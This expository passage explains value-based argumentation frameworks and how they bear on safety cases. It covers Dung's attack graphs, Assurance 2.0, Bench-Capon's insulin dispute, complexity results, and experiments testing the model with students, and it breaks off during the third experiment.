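# Value-based argumentation frameworks and why different audiences accept or reject the same safety argument

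## Safety cases, arguments and audiences

A value-based argumentation framework is a formal model of disagreement in which each audience ranks the values at stake, and its ranking determines which objections succeed. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced the model in 2002. It draws on the theory of legal argument but also fits some disagreements in safety engineering. A company, a regulator and a plant's neighbours may read the same argument for the plant's safety, dispute none of its facts, and still reach different verdicts.

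Such an argument often takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This wording is adapted from a 2007 British defence standard, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Britain's nuclear industry had formally adopted safety cases by 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the car industry, hospitals and the builders of high-rise blocks have since followed. Before safety cases, many industries assured safety by checking a design against a list of product rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited these lists, because a company could satisfy every rule without asking whether its own system was safe.

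Airliner developers need a safety argument because testing alone would take too long to show that an aircraft is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the figures in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Certifiers want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected in the whole working life of an aircraft type, or about one failure in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. The developer therefore has to combine a feasible amount of testing with reasons to think that the design contained few faults before testing began, and someone has to write those reasons down and connect them.

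Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide the resulting document into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They also describe its usual route. The developer writes the case ahead of a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and it then goes to whoever must decide, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whose account *LLMs as Judges* (2025) summarises, makes the certification authority responsible for acceptance: it should accept a case that has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. In the older safety industries the work does not stop there, and the developer keeps revising the case until the system goes out of service. (Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI have mostly dropped this habit and concentrate on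 the moment of release.)

This route has no stop for the passengers, patients or neighbours who will bear the risk. They rely on the case all the same.

### Safe enough for whom

Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A numerical threshold is very useful because a reviewer can ask whether the evidence shows that the risk is below it. But no test of the model could show that one in ten million is the right probability or that 1,000 deaths is the right event to count. Both figures are choices, and a reader who would have chosen stricter ones can find no mistake in the argument and still be unsatisfied.

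"Compelling" has the same gap, since a case has to compel somebody. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, noticed this in the British definition. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), he set aside "compelling" and "comprehensible" as subjective and concentrated on "valid". That is sensible for a logician, but it leaves out the two words that depend on the audience.

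In *The New Rhetoric*, published in English in 1969, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca held that the acceptability of an argument depends on its audience as well as on the argument and its rivals. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, name the book as the original inspiration for the formal model. Perelman came from jurisprudence and had courts in mind. When people oppose each other over a decision, he wrote, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They differ over which rule applies, which ends to pursue, what the values mean, and how to interpret and describe the facts. His claim is therefore about more than values, since two audiences might agree on every measurement and still disagree over whether to call an event an accident or a near miss.

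Courts treat disagreement as normal. Appeal courts usually seat an odd number of judges so that a split vote still yields a decision, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the US Supreme Court divided five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018. A sceptic could still say that in every split one side has misunderstood something, and that better information or clearer thinking would lead the judges to agree.

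The philosopher John Searle argued that even among perfectly rational agents with perfect information, "rational disagreement will still occur", because they may hold different values and interests, each of them rationally acceptable. He explained this using the idea of direction of fit. A belief has to fit the world, so if two engineers disagree about whether a train stops within 800 metres, there is one right answer, whatever either of them would prefer. When people act, they try to make the world fit their aims, and two people who know all the same facts may want different futures. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples include a taste for vanilla over chocolate and support for higher taxes by someone who cares more about equality than about growth.

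A safety case involves both beliefs, such as what the braking distance is, and actions, since accepting that the train is safe enough means letting it run. Under Searle's distinction, residents who reject the braking figure because they dislike the railway are engaging in wishful thinking, but those who accept the figure and still oppose the railway may be making no mistake. Many disputes about safety, however, are ordinary disputes about facts in which somebody is wrong.

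### Arguments as a graph

Separating the two kinds of dispute requires a way to work out what follows from a set of arguments and objections. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung supplied one in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which aimed to study how people argue and to find ways of running that process on a computer. His framework is a pair ⟨*Ar*, *att*⟩, where *Ar* is a set of arguments and *att* lists which of them attack which. If an attacking argument stands, it is a reason to reject the argument it attacks. The framework leaves out everything else about the arguments, including their subject, so it can be drawn as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

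Take an imaginary new railway line with computer-controlled signals, and three arguments about it:

- *Trials*: the signalling software is reliable, since it ran for a year of trials without a dangerous failure.
- *Old version*: the trials tell us nothing about this line, since the engineers ran them on an earlier version of the software.
- *Records*: the version records show that the software in the trials and the software on the line are identical.

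*Old version* attacks *Trials*, and *Records* attacks *Old version*. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another, so a conflict-free set can contain both *Trials* and *Records* but not both *Trials* and *Old version*. A set defends an argument if its members attack every attacker of that argument. *Records* defends *Trials* by attacking *Old version*. The set containing only *Trials* is conflict-free but does not defend *Trials* against *Old version*, so a reasonable person could not accept *Trials* alone.

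A preferred extension is a set of arguments that is free of internal conflict, answers every attack on its members, and cannot be enlarged without losing one of those two properties. The railway example has exactly one, {*Trials*, *Records*}, which we can also find by following the attacks. Nothing attacks *Records*, so it is accepted. *Records* attacks *Old version*, so *Old version* is rejected. *Trials* is then accepted, because *Old version* was its only attacker. Whatever their opinion of railways, anyone who agrees that these three arguments and two attacks are the whole dispute must therefore accept *Trials*.

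Now add two arguments about what to do:

- *Open now*: open the line this summer, since the towns along it have no other public transport.
- *Wait*: open it next year, once a backup system is in place, since the backup will lower the remaining risk of a collision.

The line can't both open this summer and stay shut until next year, so *Open now* and *Wait* attack each other. Each defends itself by attacking its only attacker. The graph now has two preferred extensions: {*Trials*, *Records*, *Open now*} and {*Trials*, *Records*, *Wait*}. Dung also defined a more cautious standard, the grounded extension, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adds those that the arguments already included defend. Here it contains *Trials* and *Records* but neither plan.

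The calculation settles the factual dispute but not the choice between the options. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that, in a dilemma like this, the cautious standard permits neither option, while preferred extensions permit both and give no reason to pick one. In Dung's model, every attack counts equally for every audience. Bench-Capon's version relaxes that assumption by assigning each argument a value and using the audience's ranking of those values to decide which attacks succeed.

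### The case that leaves no doubt

Safety engineers have good reason to be uneasy about a method that can end in two acceptable answers, because a certificate that depends on who reads the case seems to offer little assurance. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist at the consultancy Adelard, aim for a single verdict instead. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the manifesto for their approach of the same name, requires a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that its makers have dealt with every identified doubt and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the verdict.

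The idea comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Rushby explains it with an example of Bertrand Russell's. Alice looks at a clock that reads two, and it is indeed two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time. An engineer would object that Alice never considered whether the clock might be faulty. A doubt like that is a defeater, meaning a claim which, if one came to believe it, would leave the original belief without justification. (This is an older and separate use of the word from "defeat" in value-based argumentation, where an attack may defeat an argument for one audience and fail for another. A defeater in Assurance 2.0 makes no reference to an audience.)

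The developer builds the argument as something close to a logical proof, in which each group of smaller claims must guarantee the larger claim above it. Anyone may then attach a defeater to any part. While the defeater is open, the claim it touches counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the defeater, change the argument or the system to remove it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt if it is small enough. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) therefore treats active defeaters as a temporary part of development and review. Because they want a document in which no conflict is left, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, found no direct use for Dung's theory, which determines which arguments survive a conflict.

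Rushby answers the objection that nobody can rule out doubts nobody has thought of by making completeness a claim that evidence can support. If a case claims safety because the engineers have dealt with every hazard, it must also claim that the hazard analysis found them all, and back this with evidence about the method and the care that went into it. Such a claim could still be false, but it gives reviewers something specific to challenge. The standard is demanding and has not become dominant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence in a case. The paper still adopts the approach, as one of the most developed for quantifying confidence.

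In the 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case serves at least two audiences: developers, who must explore every detail, and evaluators, who must understand the reasoning and check selected parts in depth. These audiences differ in their tasks and in how closely they read. When the two sides cannot agree about a defeater, each may build an argument for its own view, and the investigation should eventually find the defeater true or false. This suits *Old version*, because somebody can check the records. It would not help with *Wait*, where there is nothing further to investigate because everyone already agrees that the backup would lower the risk and that the towns have no other transport.

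The difference between audiences gets in through the residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby show that, if the developer has identified all of these doubts and checked the argument's logical form, the probability that the top claim is false is at most the sum of their probabilities:

*P*(top claim false) ≤ *P*(gaps in the deduction) + *P*(doubts about evidence) + *P*(doubts about reasoning steps)

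The risk from each residual doubt, meaning its likelihood combined with its worst consequences, must then fall below a "threshold for concern". Small doubts can add up, so ten of one kind might be acceptable where a hundred would not. For now, the 2022 report leaves the threshold to the best efforts of expert reviewers.

Suppose everyone has the same evidence and agrees that the remaining doubts about the railway signals amount to one fatal collision in 10,000 years. An operator whose threshold for concern is one in 1,000 years will class these doubts as minor, so the case is indefeasible by that threshold. Residents whose threshold is one in 100,000 years will class them as significant, and Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to eliminate or reduce significant doubts before the case can pass. Indefeasibility therefore assumes that the people who must accept a case share a threshold, or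 at least defer to whoever sets it.

Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that a developer who needs a number should, as they recommend, state it in the top claim. "Fewer than one fatal collision in 10,000 years" is a claim about the world, with the direction of fit of a belief, so it is fair to ask for a case that would satisfy any competent reader, residents included. People could still disagree about whether this was the right claim to establish, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists among the uncertainties that Assurance 2.0 has to handle. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) also distinguish the confidence that an argument provides from the confidence that a decision requires. A search for defeaters can raise the confidence an argument provides, but the confidence required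 depends partly on what the people deciding stand to gain or lose. Rushby concedes that the final step, accepting a case, is "a purely human judgment".

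## The insulin dispute: how a ranking of values decides which attacks succeed

Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that was not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he reaches the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was Hal justified, and does he owe Carla compensation? The legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed the case in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), and the legal scholar George Christie disagreed with him about compensation in 2000. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon made their disagreement the main example for his model. The case suits his model because nobody disputes what Hal did.

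Coleman's position comes out as three arguments, each resting on one value:

- *A* (life): Hal was justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
- *B* (property): Hal acted wrongly, because it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- *C* (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.

*B* attacks *A*, and *C* attacks *B*. If we ignore the values and use Dung's method, we accept *C* because nothing attacks it, so we reject *B* and accept *A*. Hal may therefore take the insulin but has to pay for it, which appears to be Coleman's view.

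A lawyer might object to the wording of *C*. Christie, in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie*, discusses a distinction between infringing a right and violating it. On this view, Hal infringes Carla's right by using her insulin and therefore owes her compensation, but he would violate it only if he acted wrongly. Someone who accepts this distinction will say that the payment makes up for the infringement without undoing it, and may doubt that *C* attacks *B* at all. Bench-Capon sets such objections aside by assuming that the disputants agree on what the arguments are and which attack which, and differ only over which attacks succeed.

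### Defeat for an audience

Bench-Capon holds that an argument about what to do usually has the form "in these circumstances we should do this, because it would promote some good". An opponent can deny the circumstances, deny that the action would promote the good, or propose an incompatible action that would promote the same good. Dung's model handles all three objections. But an opponent can also deny that the good is worth promoting, or say that the action would interfere with something more important. Bench-Capon built his model for the last of these objections and assumes that everyone involved regards every value in the dispute as a good.

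Formally, a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) has five parts:

⟨*Ar*, *att*, *V*, *val*, *P*⟩

*Ar* and *att* are Dung's arguments and attacks, except that *Ar* must be finite and no argument may attack itself. *V* is a non-empty set of values. The function *val* assigns each argument one value from *V*, the one that accepting the argument promotes or defends, so *val*(*A*) = life. Many real arguments promote several values, which this definition does not allow for. *P* is the set of possible audiences, and each audience is an ordering of *V*.

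For an audience *p*, an argument *x* defeats an argument *y* if and only if

(*x*, *y*) ∈ *att* and not *val*(*y*) >ₚ *val*(*x*)

where *v* >ₚ *w* means that *p* ranks *v* above *w*. An attack therefore fails only if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. If the two arguments have the same value, or the audience has no preference between their values, the attack succeeds.

Bench-Capon then repeats Dung's definitions with "defeats" in place of "attacks", so conflict-free sets and preferred extensions can differ between audiences. An audience can thus accept both an argument and another argument that attacks it. For example, someone who wants higher taxes for the sake of equality can still agree that enterprise deserves a reward.

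An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience in *P*. It is subjectively acceptable if it belongs to some preferred extension of at least one audience, and indefensible if no audience can accept it. Under these definitions, every objectively acceptable argument is also subjectively acceptable, but "subjectively acceptable" is more useful when reserved for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject, as it is here.

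*Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Dunne, 2002) connects objective acceptability with Perelman's "universal audience", an imagined audience of everyone who understands the reasons. Objective acceptability is a little weaker than it sounds, though. It means that the argument stays acceptable in this particular graph however the values are ranked, but adding a new argument could still change that.

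### Life first or property first

Nothing attacks *C* among Coleman's three arguments, so both audiences accept it. Both reject *B*, because *C* attacks it and an attack between arguments that share a value always succeeds. The audiences differ only over *B*'s attack on *A*, which fails if life ranks above property and succeeds if property ranks higher. Since *B* is rejected either way, both audiences accept {*A*, *C*}, and *A* and *C* are objectively acceptable.

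Christie did not want to insist on compensation, and his reply adds a fourth argument:

- *D* (life): Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay for it, because nobody should die of poverty. Since a poor Hal would owe nothing, a Hal who can afford to pay owes nothing either.

The last step looks shaky to me, since we can excuse people from debts they cannot pay without excusing everybody else. But I'll assume it holds, so that *D* attacks *C*.

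In Dung's model, this plea on Hal's behalf gets him condemned. *D* stands, so *C* falls, so *B* stands, so *A* falls, and the only preferred extension is {*B*, *D*}. The two rankings give different results:

- Life above property: *D* defeats *C*, and with *C* gone *B* stands. But *B*'s attack on *A* fails, so *A* stands as well. This audience accepts {*A*, *B*, *D*}. Infringing property rights is wrong, but saving a life matters more, and Hal need not pay.
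- Property above life: *D*'s attack on *C* fails, so *C* stands and defeats *B*, the only argument that could have defeated *A*. Nothing attacks *D*. This audience accepts {*A*, *C*, *D*}, and Hal has to pay.

The audiences now disagree about compensation, but both still accept *A*. *D* could bring down *A* only by defeating *C*, which would leave *B* free to defeat *A*. Any audience that ranks property above life blocks *D*'s attack on *C*, and any audience that ranks life above property blocks *B*'s attack on *A*, so every complete ranking blocks one of the two. Bench-Capon generalises this into a shortcut. When tracing a line of attackers back from an argument, one can stop as soon as a value reappears after a different value.

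Ranking values can also lead an audience to reject an argument that Dung's model accepts. For example, an argument from life might attack an argument from property, which in turn attacks a second argument from property. Dung's model accepts the second property argument because the argument from life defeats its attacker. An audience that puts property first ignores the attack from life, so the first property argument survives and defeats the second.

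Suppose that somebody still wants Hal to pay. The natural answer to *D* is:

- *E* (property): poverty is no defence to theft, since we prosecute starving people who steal food.

With *E* added, the five arguments form a ring in which *A* attacks *E*, *E* attacks *D*, *D* attacks *C*, *C* attacks *B*, and *B* attacks *A*. Dung's model accepts none of them, as its only preferred extension is the empty set. The value-based model still gives definite answers, but *E* persuades only people who already agreed with its conclusion. For an audience that puts life first, *E*'s attack on *D* fails and the verdict is {*A*, *B*, *D*}, as before. An audience that puts property first accepts {*A*, *C*, *E*}, but it already thought that Hal should pay.

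To move an audience that puts life first, an opponent needs another argument from life. Bench-Capon and Dunne give this as general advice to debaters: an attack from a different value may win over some audiences, but only an attack from the same value can hope to win over all of them. So the opponent tries:

- *F* (life): by using Carla's insulin, Hal is endangering her life.

*F* attacks *A*. Hal's defenders can answer that Carla is in no danger if Hal properly compensates her, so *C* attacks *F*.

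For the audience that puts life first, the only attackers of *D* and *F* are *E* and *C*, which are arguments from property, so their attacks fail and *D* and *F* stand. *D* defeats *C*, so *B* stands, and *F* defeats *A*, so *E* stands. The verdict is {*B*, *D*, *E*, *F*}, and Hal was not justified. For the audience that puts property first, the attacks on *C* and *E* fail. *C* defeats *B* and *F*, and *E* defeats *D*, which leaves *A* with no attackers. The verdict is {*A*, *C*, *E*}.

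Hal's right to save his life now depends on ranking life below property. This looks perverse, but there is a sensible explanation. The audience that puts life first accepted *D*, which lets Hal off compensating Carla, and his compensation was the only thing in the graph that kept her out of danger. Those who hold Hal to his debt can say that Carla will be safe. (It would not help to reclassify *C* as an argument from life, since *D* would defeat it all the same.)

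Bench-Capon has graphed this dispute in other ways. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), which introduced the model, he included the principle that nobody should preserve their own life by endangering someone else's, and he let the duty to compensate attack Hal's justification directly. On that graph, the unqualified claim that Hal was justified is indefensible, and Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it. In *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (2004), Dunne and Bench-Capon reasoned that the immediate threat to Hal overrides a potential threat to Carla. On their graph, every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin.

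Hal's justification is indefensible in 2002, subjectively acceptable in 2003 once *F* is included, and objectively acceptable in 2004. Each result follows from its own graph, and the graphs contain different arguments and attacks. Two people who share a ranking can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they draw different graphs. A ranking explains a disagreement only if the parties already agree on what the arguments are.

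### Why a complete ranking leaves one answer

In each calculation so far, a ranking of life and property has produced exactly one set of acceptable arguments. Bench-Capon proved that this set, the audience's preferred extension, is always unique and non-empty if no cycle of attacks lies within a single value and the audience's ranking is complete, meaning that it places every value above or below every other.

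The clearest proof of the main step is in Dunne (2010), in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*. The whole argument goes like this:

1. Fix the audience and delete every attack that fails for it. In each attack that remains, the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the target's.
2. Suppose that some of the remaining attacks formed a cycle. Following the arrows, we could stay at the same value or move down the ranking, but never move up. Yet we would have to come back to where we started. We could therefore never have moved down, and the whole cycle would lie within one value. The condition rules that out, so no cycle remains.
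3. A finite graph without cycles has at least one argument that nothing attacks. Otherwise we could walk backwards from attacker to attacker for ever, and with finitely many arguments we would sooner or later meet one of them again, which would make a cycle.
4. Every preferred extension must contain these unattacked arguments. An extension cannot include anything they attack, because it would have no way to answer the attack. Adding them therefore causes no conflict, and a preferred extension is already as large as it can be.
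5. Everything that they attack must stay out. Remove the accepted and the rejected arguments from the graph. What is left is smaller and still has no cycles, so it again has arguments with no remaining attackers. The arguments already accepted defend these new ones, and they too must go in.
6. Repeat until no arguments are left. At no point was there a choice, so the result is unique, and step 3 guarantees that it contains something.

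The proof doubles as a recipe for finding the extension. Bench-Capon and Dunne call their version of it EXTEND:

1. Delete the attacks that fail for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that has no remaining attacker.
3. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
4. Remove the accepted and rejected arguments, and go back to step 2 until none are left.

When life is ranked first, the first pass over arguments *A* to *F* accepts *D* and *F* and rejects *C* and *A*. The second pass accepts *B* and *E*, and the procedure stops.

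The theorem also applies to the two railway plans, which Dung's model left unresolved. Suppose that opening the line now promotes access to transport and that waiting for the backup system protects life. The two arguments attack each other, but their values differ, so any complete ranking removes one of the attacks. An audience that ranks access above life accepts opening now, and one that ranks life above access accepts waiting. If an audience has no preference between the two values, both attacks succeed and there are again two preferred extensions, as in Dung's model.

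Bench-Capon regards any cycle of attacks within one value as a sure sign of flawed reasoning, which seems too strong. He compares an odd-length cycle to a paradox, since it leaves nothing in the cycle to believe, and an even-length one to a dilemma. But engineers might have to choose between installing a backup system and running the trains more slowly, with money and time for only one of them. Both plans protect life and each excludes the other, so the two arguments form a cycle within a single value, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Ranking the values doesn't help the engineers choose, so they need to find out which plan would save more lives.

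### Why everyone must rank fact highest

People who tell the story of Hal and Carla usually add that Hal checked her supply before he took anything. The detail is there to keep *F* out of the discussion, and the model can represent it as an argument:

- *G* (fact): Carla has plenty of insulin.

*G* attacks *F* but promotes neither life nor property, so it needs a value of its own. Bench-Capon treats fact as if it were a value and requires every reasonable audience to rank it highest.

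Without this requirement, an audience could rank life above fact and fact above property. *G*'s attack on *F* would then fail, and the audience would accept {*B*, *D*, *E*, *F*, *G*}. It would believe both that Carla has plenty of insulin and that Hal is endangering her life by using some of it. Bench-Capon calls this wishful thinking. Valuing life highly doesn't justify holding both beliefs, because condemning Hal does nothing to protect Carla if she has enough insulin.

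Making fact the highest value for everyone only requires removing some orderings from *P*. *G* now defeats *F* for every remaining audience. Audiences that rank life second accept {*A*, *B*, *D*, *G*}, and those that rank property second accept {*A*, *C*, *E*, *G*}. *A* is therefore objectively acceptable again, and the audiences once more disagree only about compensation.

Under this rule, much depends on which statements are labelled "fact". "Carla has ten vials left" is clearly a fact, but "The risk to Carla is negligible" combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much it matters. If a party gets the whole sentence classified as fact, attacks based on other people's values can't defeat that judgement. The rule is therefore safe only if the parties separate the estimate from the judgement before they assign values.

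Facts may also be in doubt. Suppose that Hal did not check, and someone objects:

- *H* (fact): Carla does not have plenty of insulin.

*G* and *H* attack each other, and both have the value fact, so no ranking can break the cycle. The uniqueness theorem no longer applies. Each audience now has two preferred extensions, one for each way of settling the question:

| Ranking | If *G* is true | If *H* is true |
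|---|---|---|
| Fact, life, property | {*A*, *B*, *D*, *G*} | {*B*, *D*, *E*, *F*, *H*} |
| Fact, property, life | {*A*, *C*, *E*, *G*} | {*A*, *C*, *E*, *H*} |

(Bench-Capon's paper leaves *E* out of the set at the top right. It belongs there, since *A* is its only attacker and *F* has defeated *A*.)

For those who put life above property, the verdict on Hal depends entirely on how much insulin Carla had. Those who put property first accept *A* regardless of the amount, because they expect Hal to compensate Carla and so remove any danger. Counting the vials could therefore change the first group's minds, but it would not affect whether the second group accepts *A*.

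In Bench-Capon's account of persuasion, the person being persuaded may resolve an uncertain fact in whichever way suits them, but the persuader may not. A determined challenger who puts life first can choose to believe *H* and so resist *A*. An argument is sure to persuade everyone only if it appears in every preferred extension under every permitted ranking. No argument appears in all four sets in the table, so none is sure to persuade everyone. Bench-Capon advises settling the facts before arguing about values, or stipulating them in the story, as the philosophers do.

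A safety case puts the burden of proof in much the same place, since the developer has to show that the system is safe and the reviewer does not have to show that it is dangerous. But in the graph, a bare denial such as *H* attacks *G* just as effectively as a careful stock count would, and the model does not record that one of them is far more likely to be true. The remedy is to add the evidence as a further argument. If Hal opened the fridge and counted ten vials, that argument attacks *H* and nothing attacks it in return, so *H* is rejected, *G* is accepted, and the challenger no longer has the choice. If the evidence leaves a real probability on both sides, the model cannot express it.

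### The cost of checking every ranking

For a single known ranking, the calculation is easy. Dunne and Bench-Capon show that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. In this respect the value-based model is simpler than Dung's, where finding out whether any preferred extension contains a given argument can be very hard.

The difficulty returns when the ranking is unknown. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one ranking is NP-complete. We can check a proposed ranking quickly, but finding one that works may take a long search, and unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast in every case. Deciding whether an argument is accepted under every ranking is coNP-complete. A single ranking under which the argument fails is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it may require checking all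 of them.

Dunne and Bench-Capon's proof translates 3-SAT, a famously hard puzzle, into a dispute about values. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false meets them all. For each variable, they create a pair of values, and ranking the first above the second stands for making the variable true. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks the same target argument. An audience can accept the target only if all of these attackers are defeated under its ranking, which requires an assignment that meets every condition. A fast general test for subjective acceptability would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. For objective acceptability, they add one more argument, which only the target attacks. Every audience accepts this extra argument exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

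They also asked how hard it is to find the crux of a dispute. A pair of values is critical for an argument if some audience that ranks the pair one way accepts the argument and no audience that ranks it the other way does. For instance, life and property are a critical pair for *A* once *F* is included. In general, deciding whether a pair is critical is probably harder than either of the other two problems, so there is no reliable shortcut to finding the one preference that decides the dispute.

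The obvious method is to try every ranking, and *k* values have *k*! complete rankings. Two values have 2, five have 120, and ten have 3,628,800. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, call ten values impractical. That seems pessimistic for a small graph, since each ranking needs only one quick run of the procedure. Fifteen values have about 1.3 trillion rankings, and Dunne says that some natural disputes involve fifteen or more values.

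Researchers have therefore looked for kinds of dispute that allow a faster method. Restricting the shape of the argument graph helps little. In Dung's model a graph without cycles is easy, but Dunne had shown that the value-based problems stay hard even if the arguments form a tree. Kim and colleagues explain this by pointing out that two arguments with the same value are linked even if neither attacks the other, because moving the value up or down the ranking moves both. These hidden links can form cycles in a graph that looks like a tree.

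Dunne avoided checking every ranking by drawing a graph of the values, with an arrow from one value to another wherever an argument with the first value attacks an argument with the second. If this value graph is a tree, many rankings give the same result for a given argument, and the number of cases to check is at most 2 to the power (*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of values. With fifteen values, that is 16,384 instead of 1.3 trillion. If the values form an unbranching chain, the number of cases grows only with the square of the number of values.

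Dunne had also conjectured that the problems would become easy if no more than two arguments shared any value. Kim and colleagues disproved this by showing that the problems stay hard under that restriction, even if only one attack in the graph is between arguments with the same value. The problems become easy if the arguments also divide into two groups with no attacks within either group, as in a debate where neither side contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues found another easy class by adding the hidden links to the argument graph. If the resulting graph is close enough to a tree, by a measure they define, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the dispute.

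(At the other extreme, each argument might have a value all to itself. Every argument is then acceptable to an audience that ranks its value first, and any argument with an attacker is unacceptable to an audience that ranks the attacker's value first. The calculation becomes trivial, but so does the result. The model is informative because several arguments share a value, so that an audience that promotes *A* by ranking life highly has to promote *D* and *F* along with it.)

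None of this matters much for Hal and Carla's dispute, which takes two runs of the procedure. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, often only two. Dunne and Bench-Capon add that a particular legal case or political decision has few audiences even when it involves many values. If an operator, a regulator and a residents' group have each stated a ranking, three runs will show what each of them should accept, and the billions of rankings that nobody holds are irrelevant. But a developer who wants to convince people whose rankings are unknown, such as the general public, does need an objectively acceptable argument, and checking for one may be impractical unless the list of values is short.

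People's verdicts in a dispute can reveal how they rank values, even when they don't state the ranking. Someone who accepts both *A* and *B* must rank life above property, because *B* attacks *A* and the attack would otherwise have succeeded. Dunne and Bench-Capon suggest that a few well-chosen questions about which arguments a person accepts might reveal their whole ranking. This inference assumes that people reason about attacks and values as the model describes, which experiments would need to test.

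## How people judged the insulin dispute in experiments

In Bench-Capon's model, an audience's ranking of values determines which arguments it should accept. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (Bodanza and Freidin, 2023) tested whether people do accept those arguments. The participants were students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, with no background in logic or argumentation theory.

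In the first of the four experiments, 64 undergraduates answered an online form about the insulin dispute. The researchers changed Hal to a woman, Martina, to avoid gender bias. The students read close variants of Bench-Capon's first four arguments: Martina may use the insulin to save her life (*A*), she may not because it is Carla's property (*B*), she may if she replaces it (*C*), and she need not replace it, because she would be allowed to take it even if she were too poor to pay (*D*). The students said which values each argument promoted, which value mattered more, which arguments were incompatible, which defeated which, and which won.

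In Bench-Capon's graph nothing attacks *D*, so every audience should accept it, but only about 1% of the students did. The most common verdict was *A* and *C* together (31%), followed by *C* alone (23%) and *A* alone (11%). Accepting *A* and *C* is Coleman's position, and the model also yields it if we remove *D* from the graph. Bodanza and Freidin suspect that many students left *D* out because it concerns people too poor to pay, and nothing in the story indicates that Martina is poor.

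Dunne and Bench-Capon had suggested inferring a person's ranking of values from their verdicts, but this also worked poorly. About five students chose exactly *A* and *B*, which in the model means ranking life above property, yet none of them had ranked life higher.

To give the model a better chance, Bodanza and Freidin built a separate graph for each student from the defeats and values the student had reported, then compared its verdict on each argument with the student's. They could do this only for students who had linked each argument to at most one value. The VAF predicted 69.6% of these judgements correctly. A much cruder rule, which ignores attacks and accepts whatever promotes the student's preferred value, predicted 71.9%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which predicts better.

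The second experiment, with 62 new students, reversed the order:

| Rule | Experiment 1: % correct (95% interval) | Experiment 2: % correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VAF | 69.6 (65.3–73.9) | 69.4 (66.2–72.7) |
| Dung's model, without values | 66.4 (63.2–69.6) | 68.5 (66.0–71.1) |
| Preferred value only | 71.9 (69.1–74.6) | 62.9 (60.2–65.6) |
| Same guess for every student | 75 | 73 |

Bodanza and Freidin attribute the fall in the value-only rule to the questionnaire. The second group rated the importance of life and property separately, each out of ten, instead of saying which mattered more, and people who rate things separately don't always compare them.

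The last row follows from the paper's acceptance rates but is not in the paper. It shows how often one would be right by guessing that *A* and *C* win and *B* and *D* lose for every student. That guess relies on hindsight, but it ignores the students' values, and no rule beat it in either experiment. A score of 70% therefore mostly reflects that some arguments were more popular than others. It is weak evidence that the model, or its rival, explains why students disagreed.

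The second questionnaire also asked whether an important argument was missing. Of the nineteen students who wrote an answer, eleven objected to *D* or said that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Martina could phone Carla and ask. Another imagined Carla hurrying home in an emergency of her own, sure that she had insulin there. Several had come up with Bench-Capon's argument *F*, that taking the insulin endangers Carla's life, so they were judging a larger graph than the one on the form.

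### Convicting on illegal evidence

For the third experiment Bodanza and Freidin wanted an attack that clearly ran one way. They gave 56 students a paper questionnaire with two arguments about a trial:

- *Guilty* (evidence): the court should convict X, because the evidence shows that he was responsible for the crime.
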